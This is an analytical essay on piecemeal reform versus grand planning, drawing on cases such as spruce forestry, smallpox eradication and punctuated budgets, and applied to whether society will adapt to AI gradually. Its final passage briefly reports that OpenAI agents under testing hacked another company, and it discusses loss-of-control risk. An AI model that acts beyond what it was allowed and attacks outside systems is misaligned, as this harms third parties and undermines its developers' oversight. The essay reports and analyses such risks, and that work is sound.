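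3. An authoritarian state is willing to impose the design by force.
4. Civil society is too weak to resist.

The first two conditions can be useful on their own. States need registers to provide welfare, and Scott thought high modernism could even encourage reform where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens. They become dangerous when nobody can make planners listen, because every formal scheme leaves out things that people do to make it work. Scott cited the work-to-rule strike, in which workers bring production almost to a halt just by following the rules exactly. He used the Greek word *mētis* for the practical knowledge that is missing from the rules and that people learn only through experience.

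He opens with German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared a shortage of wood and wanted a steady income from their forests. One early forester sent assistants across a sample plot with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree. They put a nail in every tree, then used the number of nails left over to work out how many trees of each size the plot held. Foresters later used mathematical tables to estimate the timber in a whole forest. Then they began to make forests fit the tables by clearing the undergrowth and planting a single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows.

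Peasants lost grazing, food and medicines, but the first crop of timber was a great commercial success, and foresters around the world copied the method. A crop could take eighty years to mature. The damage became obvious only after the second planting, because the first spruces had lived off soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce, and that the harm took about a century to show clearly.

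Tanzania's planners did damage much faster. In 1973 President Julius Nyerere made living in villages compulsory, and by 1976 officials had moved at least five million people, many of them from scattered homesteads close to their fields. The government wanted to provide schools, clinics and modern farming, and it often placed the new villages along roads, where officials could reach them. By Scott's account, more than half of the villages stood on semi-arid land unsuited to permanent cultivation, so farmers had to walk long distances to usable plots. The moves disrupted farming during a drought, and the country had to import large amounts of food. Many people resisted by leaving, trading unofficially or working slowly. Scott thought this resistance and the state's weakness made the policy less destructive than it might have been.

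### What the two cases prove

The Tanzanian case fits Scott's four conditions reasonably well, but the forestry case, which he offers only as a parable, does not. Landowners looking for profit had the same reasons as state officials to plant spruce, and they didn't need a dictator to make them do it. Scott himself concludes that large-scale capitalism also imposes uniformity, and he says his book is not an argument for Hayek's free markets.

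Forestry is also an awkward case for incrementalists. Even if foresters had planted one plot at a time and measured the results, for eighty years they would have seen good reason to plant more spruce. Small steps would not have prevented the damage, because the feedback was misleading for longer than any forester's career. Keeping a variety of species would have limited it, since a pest or storm that destroys one kind of tree often spares another.

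Some critics think Scott blames the wrong condition. *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* compares his list of conditions to blaming the worst wildfires on dry brush, a long drought, strong winds and "a committed arsonist". On this view, the authoritarian state is the arsonist, and the book should have been primarily a critique of authoritarianism. This is convincing about forced resettlement, but it doesn't explain why the spruce plantations failed.

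A bigger limitation is that Scott chose his cases because they failed, so his book is good evidence about how grand plans fail but not about how often. Suppose 100 schemes meet all four of his conditions and ten of them end in catastrophe, while no other scheme does. His conditions would then be necessary for catastrophe, as he says, yet 90 of the 100 schemes that met them would have avoided it. Nobody could find that out by studying only the ten that failed.

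### An end state that planners reached

The eradication of smallpox is a clear case of success. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the goal in 1959. When the WHO stepped up the campaign in 1967, smallpox still infected at least ten million people a year and killed about two million. The last natural infection was in Somalia in October 1977. In 1978 the virus escaped from a laboratory in England and killed one more person. The WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

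Fixing the end state in advance made sense here. As long as the virus circulated anywhere, every country had to keep vaccinating or risk a new outbreak, so reaching zero cases was worth far more than getting close. Officials who aimed only for fewer cases each year might have stopped paying for the campaign just before it produced its main benefit.

The campaign kept its goal but changed its methods. It began by trying to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the population in affected countries. In late 1966 William Foege, an American doctor working in eastern Nigeria, didn't have enough vaccine for that, so he and his colleagues tracked down each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it. This stopped the spread with far fewer doses, and the campaign later made it a central part of its strategy. In India, health workers went from house to house with pictures of the disease, and officials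 offered rewards for reporting cases.

Feedback was also unusually good. Smallpox causes a distinctive rash, and the virus has no animal host in which to survive unnoticed, so a fall in cases usually meant real progress.

The World Health Organization's malaria campaign, which began in 1955, had as fixed a goal as its smallpox campaign. But it relied heavily on a standard programme of spraying houses with insecticide, which worked less well as mosquitoes became resistant. In 1969 the organisation dropped worldwide eradication of malaria as a near-term goal. The smallpox campaign's revisable methods may explain part of the difference, but smallpox was also the easier target, because one dose of a cheap vaccine gave years of protection. Two campaigns are too few to separate these explanations.

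The eradication of smallpox refutes the simple rule that nobody should commit to an end state in advance. It is consistent with Popper's view, because he named disease among the evils that governments should fight, and the campaign left the rest of society as it was. It is also consistent with Hayek's argument, because scientists supplied the vaccine while local people knew who was ill. It may be harder to reconcile with Scott's argument, because the campaign relied on official lists and great confidence in science and was not a disaster, although in its last years some teams in South Asia wronged people by vaccinating them by force.

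### When every small step makes things worse

McKenzie Alexander defends a more ambitious kind of planning. He argues that Popper offers a false choice between fixing one problem and rebuilding everything, when many problems are intertwined and reformers need to tackle several together. He borrows a picture from evolutionary biology, in which each point on a landscape is a possible set of policies and its height is how well society does under them. Reformers who accept only single changes that each make things better will climb the nearest hill and stop at the top, even if there is a higher hill across the valley.

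Health insurance provides an example. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

| | Nobody has to buy insurance | Everybody has to buy insurance |
|---|---|---|
| **Insurers may refuse sick people** | 5 | 4 |
| **Insurers must accept everyone** | 3 | 9 |

A country that starts at 5 does worse if it makes either change alone. If insurers must accept everyone but nobody has to buy, healthy people wait until they fall ill, and premiums rise. If everybody has to buy but insurers can turn sick people away, the people who most need cover can't get it. Making both changes together takes the country to 9. Econlib blames the serious flaws of American health care on the kind of piecemeal engineering Popper describes, and cites *We've Got You Covered*, in which economists Amy Finkelstein and Liran Einav propose rebuilding the system.

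An incrementalist can reply that Popper expressly allowed a blueprint for health insurance, and that a country can test a package of reforms in one place first. Massachusetts required insurers to accept everyone in the 1990s, and people who bought their own cover faced high premiums. In 2006 the state improved on this by adding subsidies and a requirement to buy insurance. Other states could learn from both steps, and in 2010 Congress adopted a similar combination for the whole country.

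Planners also need to know which combination of policies would work better. Twenty yes-or-no policies can be combined in more than a million ways, and no government can try them all. Even experts who study one package closely can misjudge how its parts fit together. Many defenders of the Affordable Care Act feared that insurance markets would collapse without the federal penalty for not having health insurance, but the markets did not collapse after Congress removed the penalty starting in 2019. McKenzie Alexander partly agrees. He thinks Popper was wrong to infer that planners can never have the knowledge they need just because they hadn't yet tried to get it, but he adds that the Soviet Union did try, with enormous effort, and failed.

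Planners therefore have a good case for reforming several institutions together when they understand how the parts interact, but a poor case for redesigning a whole society. The incrementalist's reply is also limited, because a change that reaches everyone at once has no comparison group, even if it arrives in small steps. Massachusetts could serve as a test because 49 other states had not made the same change.

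## What policy scientists objected, and the mixed-scanning compromise

A government can heed every warning from Popper, Hayek and Scott and still get into trouble by taking small steps. From the 1960s onwards, policy scientists worked out when this is likely to happen. Most accepted Lindblom's case against complete analysis but thought he had claimed too much for small steps.

### Old policies and new problems

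Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, published one of the earliest replies, *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?*, in 1964. He argued that small changes are enough only when three conditions hold together:

1. Present policies produce broadly satisfactory results.
2. The problems stay much the same over time.
3. The means of dealing with them stay much the same too.

If present policies are bad, slightly better versions of them will still be bad. Dror's example was newly independent states, whose governments did not want to keep the colonial policies they had inherited with only minor changes. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 infants die in such a country, and that small reforms cut the rate by 2 per cent a year. Halving it would take about 34 years. Lindblom later defended small steps taken in quick succession. If such steps cut the rate by 7 per cent a year, halving it would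 take under ten years. A bad starting point is therefore a stronger argument against slow reform than against small reform.

Dror's other two conditions matter because incrementalists rely on experience, which can mislead when problems or means change quickly. He pointed to armies, which tend to be well prepared for the previous war because they adjust what worked before.

Dror, who did not want to go back to the root method, proposed that policymakers roughly estimate what various options might achieve, then decide whether to minimise risk or to innovate. If they chose to minimise risk, they should proceed incrementally. He feared that Lindblom's article would let officials skip that decision, because it gave a scientific excuse to the "pro-inertia and anti-innovation forces" in every organisation.

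Officials aren't always inclined toward inertia, though. *Assessing incrementalism*, a later review of Lindblom's assumptions, argues that ignorance alone doesn't make people cautious. Leaders may well gamble if they want to look decisive, see one failing bank as a failing banking system, and face few institutional constraints. In Lindblom's theory, competing interests around such leaders are largely what keep policy changes small. Where those interests are weak, a government may make a large change without weighing it as Dror wanted.

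### Efforts too small to work

Schulman (1975), in *Nonincremental Policy Making*, argued that political scientists had concentrated on policies whose benefits governments can hand out piecemeal and had neglected indivisible ones. His main case was manned space exploration. Half the money for a moon landing might buy no landing at all, whereas half the money for a pension scheme buys roughly half the pensions.

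When President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to commit to a Moon landing, he warned that if the country meant to go only halfway, "it would be better not to go at all". NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4 per cent in 1966. After astronauts landed in 1969 there was no equally compelling next goal, and in 1970 NASA cancelled three of the remaining landings. By the mid-1970s its share had fallen to about 1 per cent.

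The space programme shows that some commitments have a minimum size, but the engineers still learned in steps. Astronauts practised docking in Earth orbit before anyone tried it near the Moon, and the crew of Apollo 10 flew the lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface without landing. But to save time, NASA flew the Saturn V rocket for the first time in 1967 with all three stages working, instead of testing them one by one.

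An incrementalist could also object that the threshold came from the goal Kennedy chose. A government that only wanted to know more about space could have bought as many unmanned probes as it could afford. This objection is fair for the Moon, but it doesn't apply where the threshold is part of the problem itself. With smallpox, countries could stop vaccinating only after the last case.

### Effects that small trials miss

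Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner, in *Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All* (1979), criticised the idea that officials can simply try something and see what happens. Some policies have threshold effects, which appear only once a change passes a certain size, or sleeper effects, which appear only after a long delay. In either case, a small trial can go well and still be followed by disaster.

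Acid rain can produce a threshold effect. Many lakes contain dissolved bicarbonate, which neutralises acid, so the first years of pollution barely change the water. Once most of the bicarbonate has gone, the same yearly dose makes the lake much more acidic, and fish die. An official who allowed slightly more pollution each year and checked the water each time would have seen reassuring results for years before the lake reached that point.

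The drug diethylstilbestrol had a sleeper effect. American doctors prescribed it from the 1940s to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in young women whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. Doctors could have started with a few patients and slowly added more without learning of this danger, because they were monitoring the mothers and the cancer appeared in the daughters.

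Goodin and Waldner concluded that people cannot interpret feedback without a theory. Lindblom had given theory only a small role, but people need one to decide what to measure, whom to follow and for how long, and to judge what would have happened without the change. With diethylstilbestrol, only someone who suspected that a drug taken in pregnancy could harm the child decades later would have known what to look for.

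Small steps also make effects harder to detect. Suppose a government tries a policy in some towns and compares them with an equal number of others. Let s be the ordinary variation between towns (the standard deviation) and d the effect of the policy. For a conventional test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, the number of towns needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 16 × (s / d)².

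If s is 10 and d is 2, the government needs about 400 towns in each group. If it halves the step for safety and the effect falls to 1, it needs about 1,600. A cautious reformer can therefore take a step so small that it does little harm but nobody learns much from it. Repeating such steps doesn't solve the problem if the harm accumulates.

Lustick (1980) argued more broadly, in *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*, that some complex environments favour relatively centralised and planned organisations, for reasons implicit in the logic of muddling through itself. Organisation theorists had recommended decentralisation and small steps as the rational response to complexity. Lustick's argument seems right, because muddling through depends on trials with tolerable failures and informative results, and a problem can be too complex to plan for and still offer neither.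 Later writers, including David Collingridge, Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse, examined how to prepare for errors that nobody can yet see.

### Bargaining between unequal groups

*Planning in Dutch cultural policy* (Blokland, 1993) describes how Robert Dahl, an early collaborator of Lindblom's, came to doubt that bargaining between interest groups served the public. Dahl thought these groups could preserve inequality, distort the public agenda and weaken people's sense of a common good. On this view, partisan mutual adjustment may correct the errors that trouble organised groups but fail to correct harms to badly organised people, even when everyone can see them.

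According to Social Science Works, Lindblom replied that governments should improve the bargaining by strengthening groups that represent neglected interests. In talks about the future of livestock farming, for example, a government could support organisations that speak for animals and the natural environment. Many American states have done something similar by paying a public advocate to argue for household electricity customers when companies ask to raise prices.

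This works only if officials want to strengthen the weaker side, and organised groups may press them not to. Lindblom also grew more worried about the hold of business on public opinion. By 1990, as *Assessing incrementalism* recounts, he was writing that elites encourage a "patterned impairment" of ordinary people's thinking. If he was right, some people will not demand a correction even when they have an advocate.

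### Etzioni's two cameras

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni agreed with Lindblom that nobody can analyse everything, but he thought small steps without a wider view amounted to drifting, since they might lead in a circle or in several directions at once. He quoted the economist Kenneth Boulding's remark that on Lindblom's account people stagger through history "like a drunk putting one disjointed incremental foot after another".

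Etzioni proposed an alternative, mixed scanning, in *Mixed-Scanning: A "Third" Approach to Decision-Making* (1967). In this approach, decision-makers carry out a broad, shallow review when they face one of the few fundamental decisions, then proceed incrementally within that decision.

Etzioni explained mixed scanning with a weather satellite. A believer in complete analysis would photograph the whole sky in detail as often as possible, and would have more pictures than anyone could study. An incrementalist would watch the places where storms had formed recently and a few areas nearby, and would miss a storm that formed somewhere new. Etzioni would use two cameras, a wide-angle one to cover the whole sky roughly and a second to examine closely any area where the first had shown signs of trouble. He admitted that this system would still miss trouble that the wide-angle camera couldn't pick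 up.

Etzioni called the smaller choices "bit decisions" and argued that they depend heavily on the fundamental ones. American defence spending rose from 5 per cent of national output in 1950 to 10.3 per cent in 1951, after the country entered the Korean War. From 1954 to 1960 it stayed between 9 and 11.3 per cent. In those later years Congress was adjusting a level that the decision to fight had set, so someone who studied only that period would see incremental budgeting and miss the decision behind it.

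In *The Active Society* (1968), Etzioni turned the idea into a procedure. In outline, decision-makers should:

1. List every option that they, their staff and their advisers can think of, including some that seem unrealistic.
2. Look briefly at each and reject any with a crippling objection, such as a lack of means, a conflict with their basic values or opposition from people whose support is essential.
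3. Examine the remaining options again in more detail, and keep repeating this until one is left.
4. Divide the chosen policy into stages, keep some resources in reserve, and put the costly and less reversible stages last where possible.
5. Review progress after the first stages, and review more broadly if each step seems right but the difficulties are getting worse.
6. Carry out a full review at set intervals even if all seems well, because a danger that was too distant to see may have come into view.

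The fourth rule improves on taking small steps in whatever order they come up. Two policies with the same ten stages can carry very different risks if one begins with the irreversible stage. The last rule is also useful because a regular review doesn't depend on somebody noticing a harm first.

The procedure is weaker on how to recognise a fundamental decision. The United States had about 16,000 military personnel in South Vietnam at the end of 1963, 23,000 a year later, 184,000 at the end of 1965 and more than 530,000 by the end of 1968. The jump in 1965 looks fundamental in retrospect, but earlier decisions had made it harder to refuse. *Mixed Scanning Model of Decision Making in Organizations* (Etzioni, 2016) defines bit decisions as ones that work out higher-order decisions or prepare for them. But a decision that prepares for a war may look routine to the people making it. Regular full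 reviews reduce this problem, though they may come too late.

*Assessing incrementalism* objects instead that incrementalism differs little from rationalism if it always combines small steps with rational analysis, which Lindblom eventually said support each other. But such a hybrid can still be a good method. *Incrementalism*, the anniversary essay on Lindblom, notes that computer scientists and operations researchers now make heavy use of his main techniques, such as searching close to the current solution, often along with the optimisation he had hoped to avoid. Programmers commonly restart a local search from several distant points so that it doesn't get stuck at a solution that is only better than its neighbours, which is close to what Etzioni wanted from his wide-angle camera.

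### A Dutch experiment with mixed scanning

Blokland describes how the Dutch government tried mixed scanning in arts funding, which had grown bit by bit through bargaining between arts organisations, advisers, officials and politicians. From 1988, the culture minister had to present a policy document and a grant plan every four years. The policy document set out general aims, and the plan stated who would receive grants. Parliament hoped the policy document would start a public debate about culture. The fundamental decisions would come from that debate, and the grants would follow from those decisions.

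The plan let institutions rely on four years of funding and take more artistic risks, and it let officials compare established orchestras with newcomers, or music with film. But when the Arts Council published 1,040 pages of advice on 316 applications in March 1992, the institutions that stood to lose money dominated public discussion. Parliament usually changed very little of what the council proposed, and a new minister could not revise the plan halfway through because it was a contract with the institutions.

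Arts grants are a small test of mixed scanning, and Blokland thinks they are unusually exposed to lobbying because outsiders can't easily check judgements of quality. Even so, the episode points to a practical weakness in the approach. A broad debate about aims competes for attention with specific losses, and the people facing those losses have much more reason to turn up.

### Long calm and sudden change

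In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones disputed that incrementalism accurately describes how policy is made, which is a separate question from whether it is good advice. They argued that policy shows punctuated equilibrium, in which long periods of small adjustments end in short bursts of large change. American nuclear power was one of their main cases. For years a small circle of officials, companies and sympathetic members of Congress controlled nuclear policy. They lost control in the late 1960s and the 1970s, when critics took the issue to other committees, the courts and the states. After 1978, utilities ordered no new reactors for decades.

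Baumgartner, Jones and their collaborators then looked for the same pattern in budgets. They collected the yearly percentage changes in many spending categories and plotted how often changes of each size occurred. If policymakers responded to many independent pressures as they arose, the plot should look roughly like a bell curve. The researchers instead found more tiny changes and more huge ones than a bell curve would have, and fewer moderate ones.

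They measured this shape with kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of their average squared value. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a higher figure indicates more extreme values. In an invented example, a programme's budget over 100 years rises by 2 per cent in 49 years, falls by 2 per cent in another 49, rises by 50 per cent once and falls by 50 per cent once.

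| Size of yearly change | Years in the invented programme | Years expected from a bell curve with the same spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent or less | 98 | about 21 |
| Between 2 and 15 per cent | 0 | about 74 |
| More than 15 per cent | 2 | about 4 |

The programme's annual budget changes have a kurtosis of about 43. Two years account for a third of the total change, but an observer who picked a year at random would almost certainly conclude that the budget changed incrementally.

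Real budgets are less tidy, but the pattern is widespread. *A general empirical law of public budgets* reports that budget changes in many Western democracies follow a power function, in which frequency falls with size much more slowly than in a bell curve. If the frequency of changes above a given size is inversely proportional to the square of that size, doubling the size makes them four times rarer. In a bell curve, going from three standard deviations to six makes them more than a million times rarer. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, later warned that the plots researchers use to identify power laws can mislead. This casts more doubt on the exact formula than on the finding that budgets mix many tiny changes with a few very large ones.

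The proposed cause is friction. People can attend to only a few problems at once, and institutions make change difficult, so pressure builds until it forces a large response. Baumgartner et al. (2009) found that, in each country they studied, kurtosis was higher in institutions where decisions were harder to make. Rey, Epp and Baumgartner (2015), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgeting in Authoritarian and Democratic Brazil*, found a modest fall in kurtosis after Brazil became a democracy. They attribute the fall partly to a democratic government's greater capacity to process information, which would fit Popper's view that free criticism helps people find errors early.

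Lindblom's description therefore holds for most years but misses much of the change. According to research summarized in *Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making*, large departures may come in crises or when the public is thoroughly aroused. This is partly good news for the correction loop, because governments can sometimes make large corrections. But the budget figures don't show whether the large changes fixed anything. A government that ignores a problem for ten years and then doubles its spending may be correcting an error late, or making a new one. A forecast that governments will muddle through with AI should allow for long neglect followed by a rushed response.

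### Conditions to check

An analyst can turn the objections into questions about any particular technology. An unfavorable answer shows where small steps are likely to fail. It doesn't prove that a plan would do better, since planners also struggle with thresholds and hidden effects.

| Condition for small steps | How to check it | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| The present situation is tolerable | Would the people affected accept ten more years of it with slight improvements? | Dror |
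| Problems stay similar | Did the faults found in the last version predict most of those in the newest one? | Dror |
| Remedies keep working | Do the safeguards built for the last version pass the same tests on the newest one? | Dror |
| Partial effort brings partial benefit | Has half the programme, somewhere, produced about half the result? | Schulman |
| Harm has no hidden threshold | Have tests gone well beyond the planned level of use without a sudden jump in harm? | Goodin and Waldner |
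| Effects appear quickly | Do the slowest known harms show up before the next step is due? | Goodin and Waldner |
| Results are readable | Did somebody write down in advance which result would stop the programme, and is the trial large enough to detect it? | Goodin and Waldner |
| Costly steps come last | Can people still undo every step taken so far, at a price they would pay? | Etzioni |
| The people harmed have influence | Can they point to a change that they or their advocates have forced? | Dahl |
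| Authorities respond in time | How long did they take to act on the last clear warning of this kind? | Baumgartner and Jones |

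## The case that society will adapt to AI as it spreads

Most of those conditions are easier to meet when a technology spreads slowly, because harms have time to show and authorities have time to act. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread slowly no matter how fast laboratories improve it. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, calls AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, so the word doesn't imply that AI is minor.

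### Four stages with different speeds

They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products on it, early users try the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. In a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan used programming as an example. The method is the large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and the product is a code editor with AI built in. Early users make simple apps with it, and in the last stage people would have software closely fitted to their needs.

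New AI methods can arrive quickly, but products take longer because a model that does well in tests may be too unreliable to use. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, but the exam emphasises knowledge of the law, and much of a lawyer's harder work has no single right answer. Development is also slow where mistakes could cause serious harm. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and retraining, but the process took over two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of driving.

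Adoption is slower still. People have to change their habits, and much of what an organisation knows is in its employees' heads, where a model can't learn it. Each industry therefore has to do much of its own trial and error. Rules and institutions may change last, if at all. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the mid-twentieth century even though the drawbacks have become obvious.

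People who expect society to adapt worry little about the speed of research because they expect adoption and adaptation to take longer. Suppose, for illustration, that a method takes two years to develop, a product three, early adoption five and full adaptation twenty. If AI made the first two stages instantaneous, the whole process would still take 25 years instead of 30. Real stages overlap, but the slowest one still largely determines the total time. The argument fails if AI also shortens the last two stages, or if it can do serious harm before reaching them.

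### Dynamos, work hours and sepsis alerts

Their main historical evidence is electrification. Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, and the economist Paul David found that electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years. Factory owners gained little while they kept their old buildings and routines. The large gains came after they rearranged their factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

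For AI itself, they cite a survey from August 2024, when about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The researchers estimated that it had raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people got about a quarter more done in the hours when they used it. The survey is now more than two years old, and people have since come to rely on AI more, at least in software. A critic notes in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that some companies now write very little code by hand.

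Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where errors can ruin lives. In an earlier review of about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, they found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They use the example of Epic's sepsis tool to explain that such fields adopt AI slowly because nobody testing a complex model can foresee every situation that will arise when it is used.

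The tool's history supports them less than they suggest. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted it since 2017. The Food and Drug Administration did not have to review it first, and nobody had to report its failures centrally. Independent results came only in 2021, from the University of Michigan's hospitals. According to figures reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the tool flagged 6,971 patients, of whom 843 had sepsis, so staff had to deal with about eight alerts for every case it caught.

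Epic overhauled its sepsis alert tool in 2022. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* describes a 2026 test at several centres, in which the second version identified patients with sepsis better than the first, but only 13 to 26 per cent of its alerts were correct. People noticed the error and tried to fix it, as the theory predicts, but hospitals had been using the tool for four years before outsiders measured how badly it worked.

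A recent warning about infrastructure also counts against the claim of slow uptake. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) reports that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI for core operations faster than anyone can safeguard it. The authors compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and expect fewer people to be able to step in as AI replaces staff. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, and named the adoption rate as a key measure to watch. Much of the risk depends on what the AI is allowed to do, because a system that advises an engineer is far less risky than one that runs the pumps.

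### Policy when nobody knows which future is coming

Narayanan and Kapoor look for policies that would help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI is right, and they say only some policies meet that test. They take this approach instead of basing policy on the estimated chance of catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from records of millions of them, but nobody has comparable records for runaway AI, and forecasters' guesses differ enormously.

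| Policy | If AI is normal technology | If uncontrollable superintelligence is a real prospect |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of failures, protection for whistleblowers, research on risks | Helps | Helps |
| Better defences against cyberattacks and engineered pathogens | Helps | Helps |
| Open models and many competing developers | Helps, by spreading power | May make AI harder to control |
| Licences and other limits on who may build powerful AI | Harms, by concentrating power | May help |

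The policies in the top row also reduce uncertainty, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a goal in itself. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the danger from AI is closer to that of nuclear war. If so, the risk depends on what people go on to do, and research can't settle it in the same way.

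"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience as its overall strategy, which requires acting before a shock. For example, a marketer and a phisher may ask a model for the same persuasive email, so training it to refuse would either block honest users or miss criminals. Email filters and browser warnings protect people regardless of who wrote the message. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies, by contrast, creates single points of failure, because many products would then share the same model and its flaws. Computer worms similarly spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

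This is a good argument for the top half of the table, but it doesn't settle the bottom half, where each policy does harm on one of the two views. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously recommend the third row and say governments should be ready to change course if AI develops differently. Anyone who makes that choice is in effect judging superintelligence unlikely, even without giving a probability. Changing course on open models is also hard, because a developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded it.

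They also oppose drastic restrictions because they think a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. This puts the burden of proof on those who want licences or a pause. That is defensible, but it would leave a government unable to act on a real danger until most of the doubters were persuaded.

### From slow adoption to institutional reform

In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, and restated the position. They now call advanced AI transformative and say that adapting to it will take "dramatic institutional change". They classify people by how seriously they take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capability and its effects. They think many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, as do many of the industry's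 fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI's capabilities, while defenders of the status quo take only the obstacles seriously. Kapoor and colleagues say they take both seriously and want more people to do the same.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to explain the difference. An enthusiast might expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease quickly, and a sceptic might reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic that trials are slow, but ask whether anything can be done about it, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulations or rethinking how regulators work. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly complains that there are detailed roadmaps for building and aligning AI but little discussion of how to prepare society to absorb it.

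The revised position is still incrementalist because it has no designed end state and relies on evidence gathered along the way. But it involves larger steps than Lindblom favoured, such as rebuilding the way a country tests medicines. It is closer to Popper, who accepted large reforms of single institutions. Resilience also requires more from governments than muddling through usually does, because somebody has to pay for the defences before the harm arrives.

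The revision also makes the original argument harder to rely on, because slow institutions were part of the reason to expect AI's effects to be manageable, and Kapoor and colleagues now want to speed some of them up. Faster drug trials would bring good medicines to patients sooner, but might leave less time to discover delayed harms like those of diethylstilbestrol. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that slowing change can provide valuable time, so they have to decide case by case which delays are useful.

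### AI beside markets and bureaucracies

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, offer another reason to think that institutions will survive the arrival of AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they class large language models with markets, bureaucracies and democracy as ways of organising relations among more people than anyone could know personally. All of these depend on what they call coarse-grainings, which are summaries that leave out most of the detail, such as prices and census categories. On this view, a language model is a summary of an enormous body of text.

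Such summaries help some people at the expense of others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners learned to mix good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to organise against rules that looked purely technical.

Some enthusiasts expect AI agents to replace officials and carry out a leader's orders exactly. Farrell and Shalizi reply with Lindblom's point that mutual adjustment may do more to coordinate a bureaucracy than orders from the top. Officials also have to weigh goals that can't be measured on a common scale. America's War Production Board, for example, had to balance military and civilian needs. Farrell and Shalizi argue that no algorithm can calculate the right balance. Their argument is a good reason to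 think AI won't take the politics out of government. But it doesn't show that AI would strike the balance worse than human officials, who have no formula either.

Farrell and Shalizi's account also raises a concern for incrementalists. Statistical models work best on common cases and may mishandle rare ones without any sign of error. An agency that uses AI to summarise thousands of public comments may get a good account of the main themes but miss the one letter that describes a new problem. This weakness may be smaller than Farrell and Shalizi suggest, because some of their evidence dates from 2019 and current models can often reason about unusual cases. It still matters for the correction loop, because an unexpected harm is likely to show up first in a few odd cases.

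### Whether AI can speed up its own spread

AI can already do some of the work of putting itself to use, whereas electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code wrote about 90 per cent of its own code. The journalist Derek Thompson describes the worry about self-improvement by contrasting AI with cars, which changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

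Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Their guide gives the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after these models were released, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an AI system cannot remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. Even if a model were smarter, its use would still have to wait for regulators and for the results of experiments on people.

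The ChatGPT example also counts against their diffusion argument. They themselves report that use of thinking models rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose a suitable model automatically, so users did not have to learn anything new. New companies could similarly get round slow organisations, since a firm that starts out with AI has no old routines to replace. The diffusion argument is therefore strongest in medicine and other regulated fields, and weakest in software, where products spread by download and most mistakes are easy to fix.

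In 2025 the two conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI learned to improve itself. By November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues took self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote. This is evidence against fully automated research for now, but models that can't write a good paper alone could still greatly speed up human researchers.

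### Harm before any product is released

Slow adoption does not protect against a model that does damage while still inside the company that built it. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that risks arise mainly from deployment. After OpenAI agents undergoing tests hacked another company, they conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) that they had paid too little attention to development and evaluation. They also said they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as cybersecurity.

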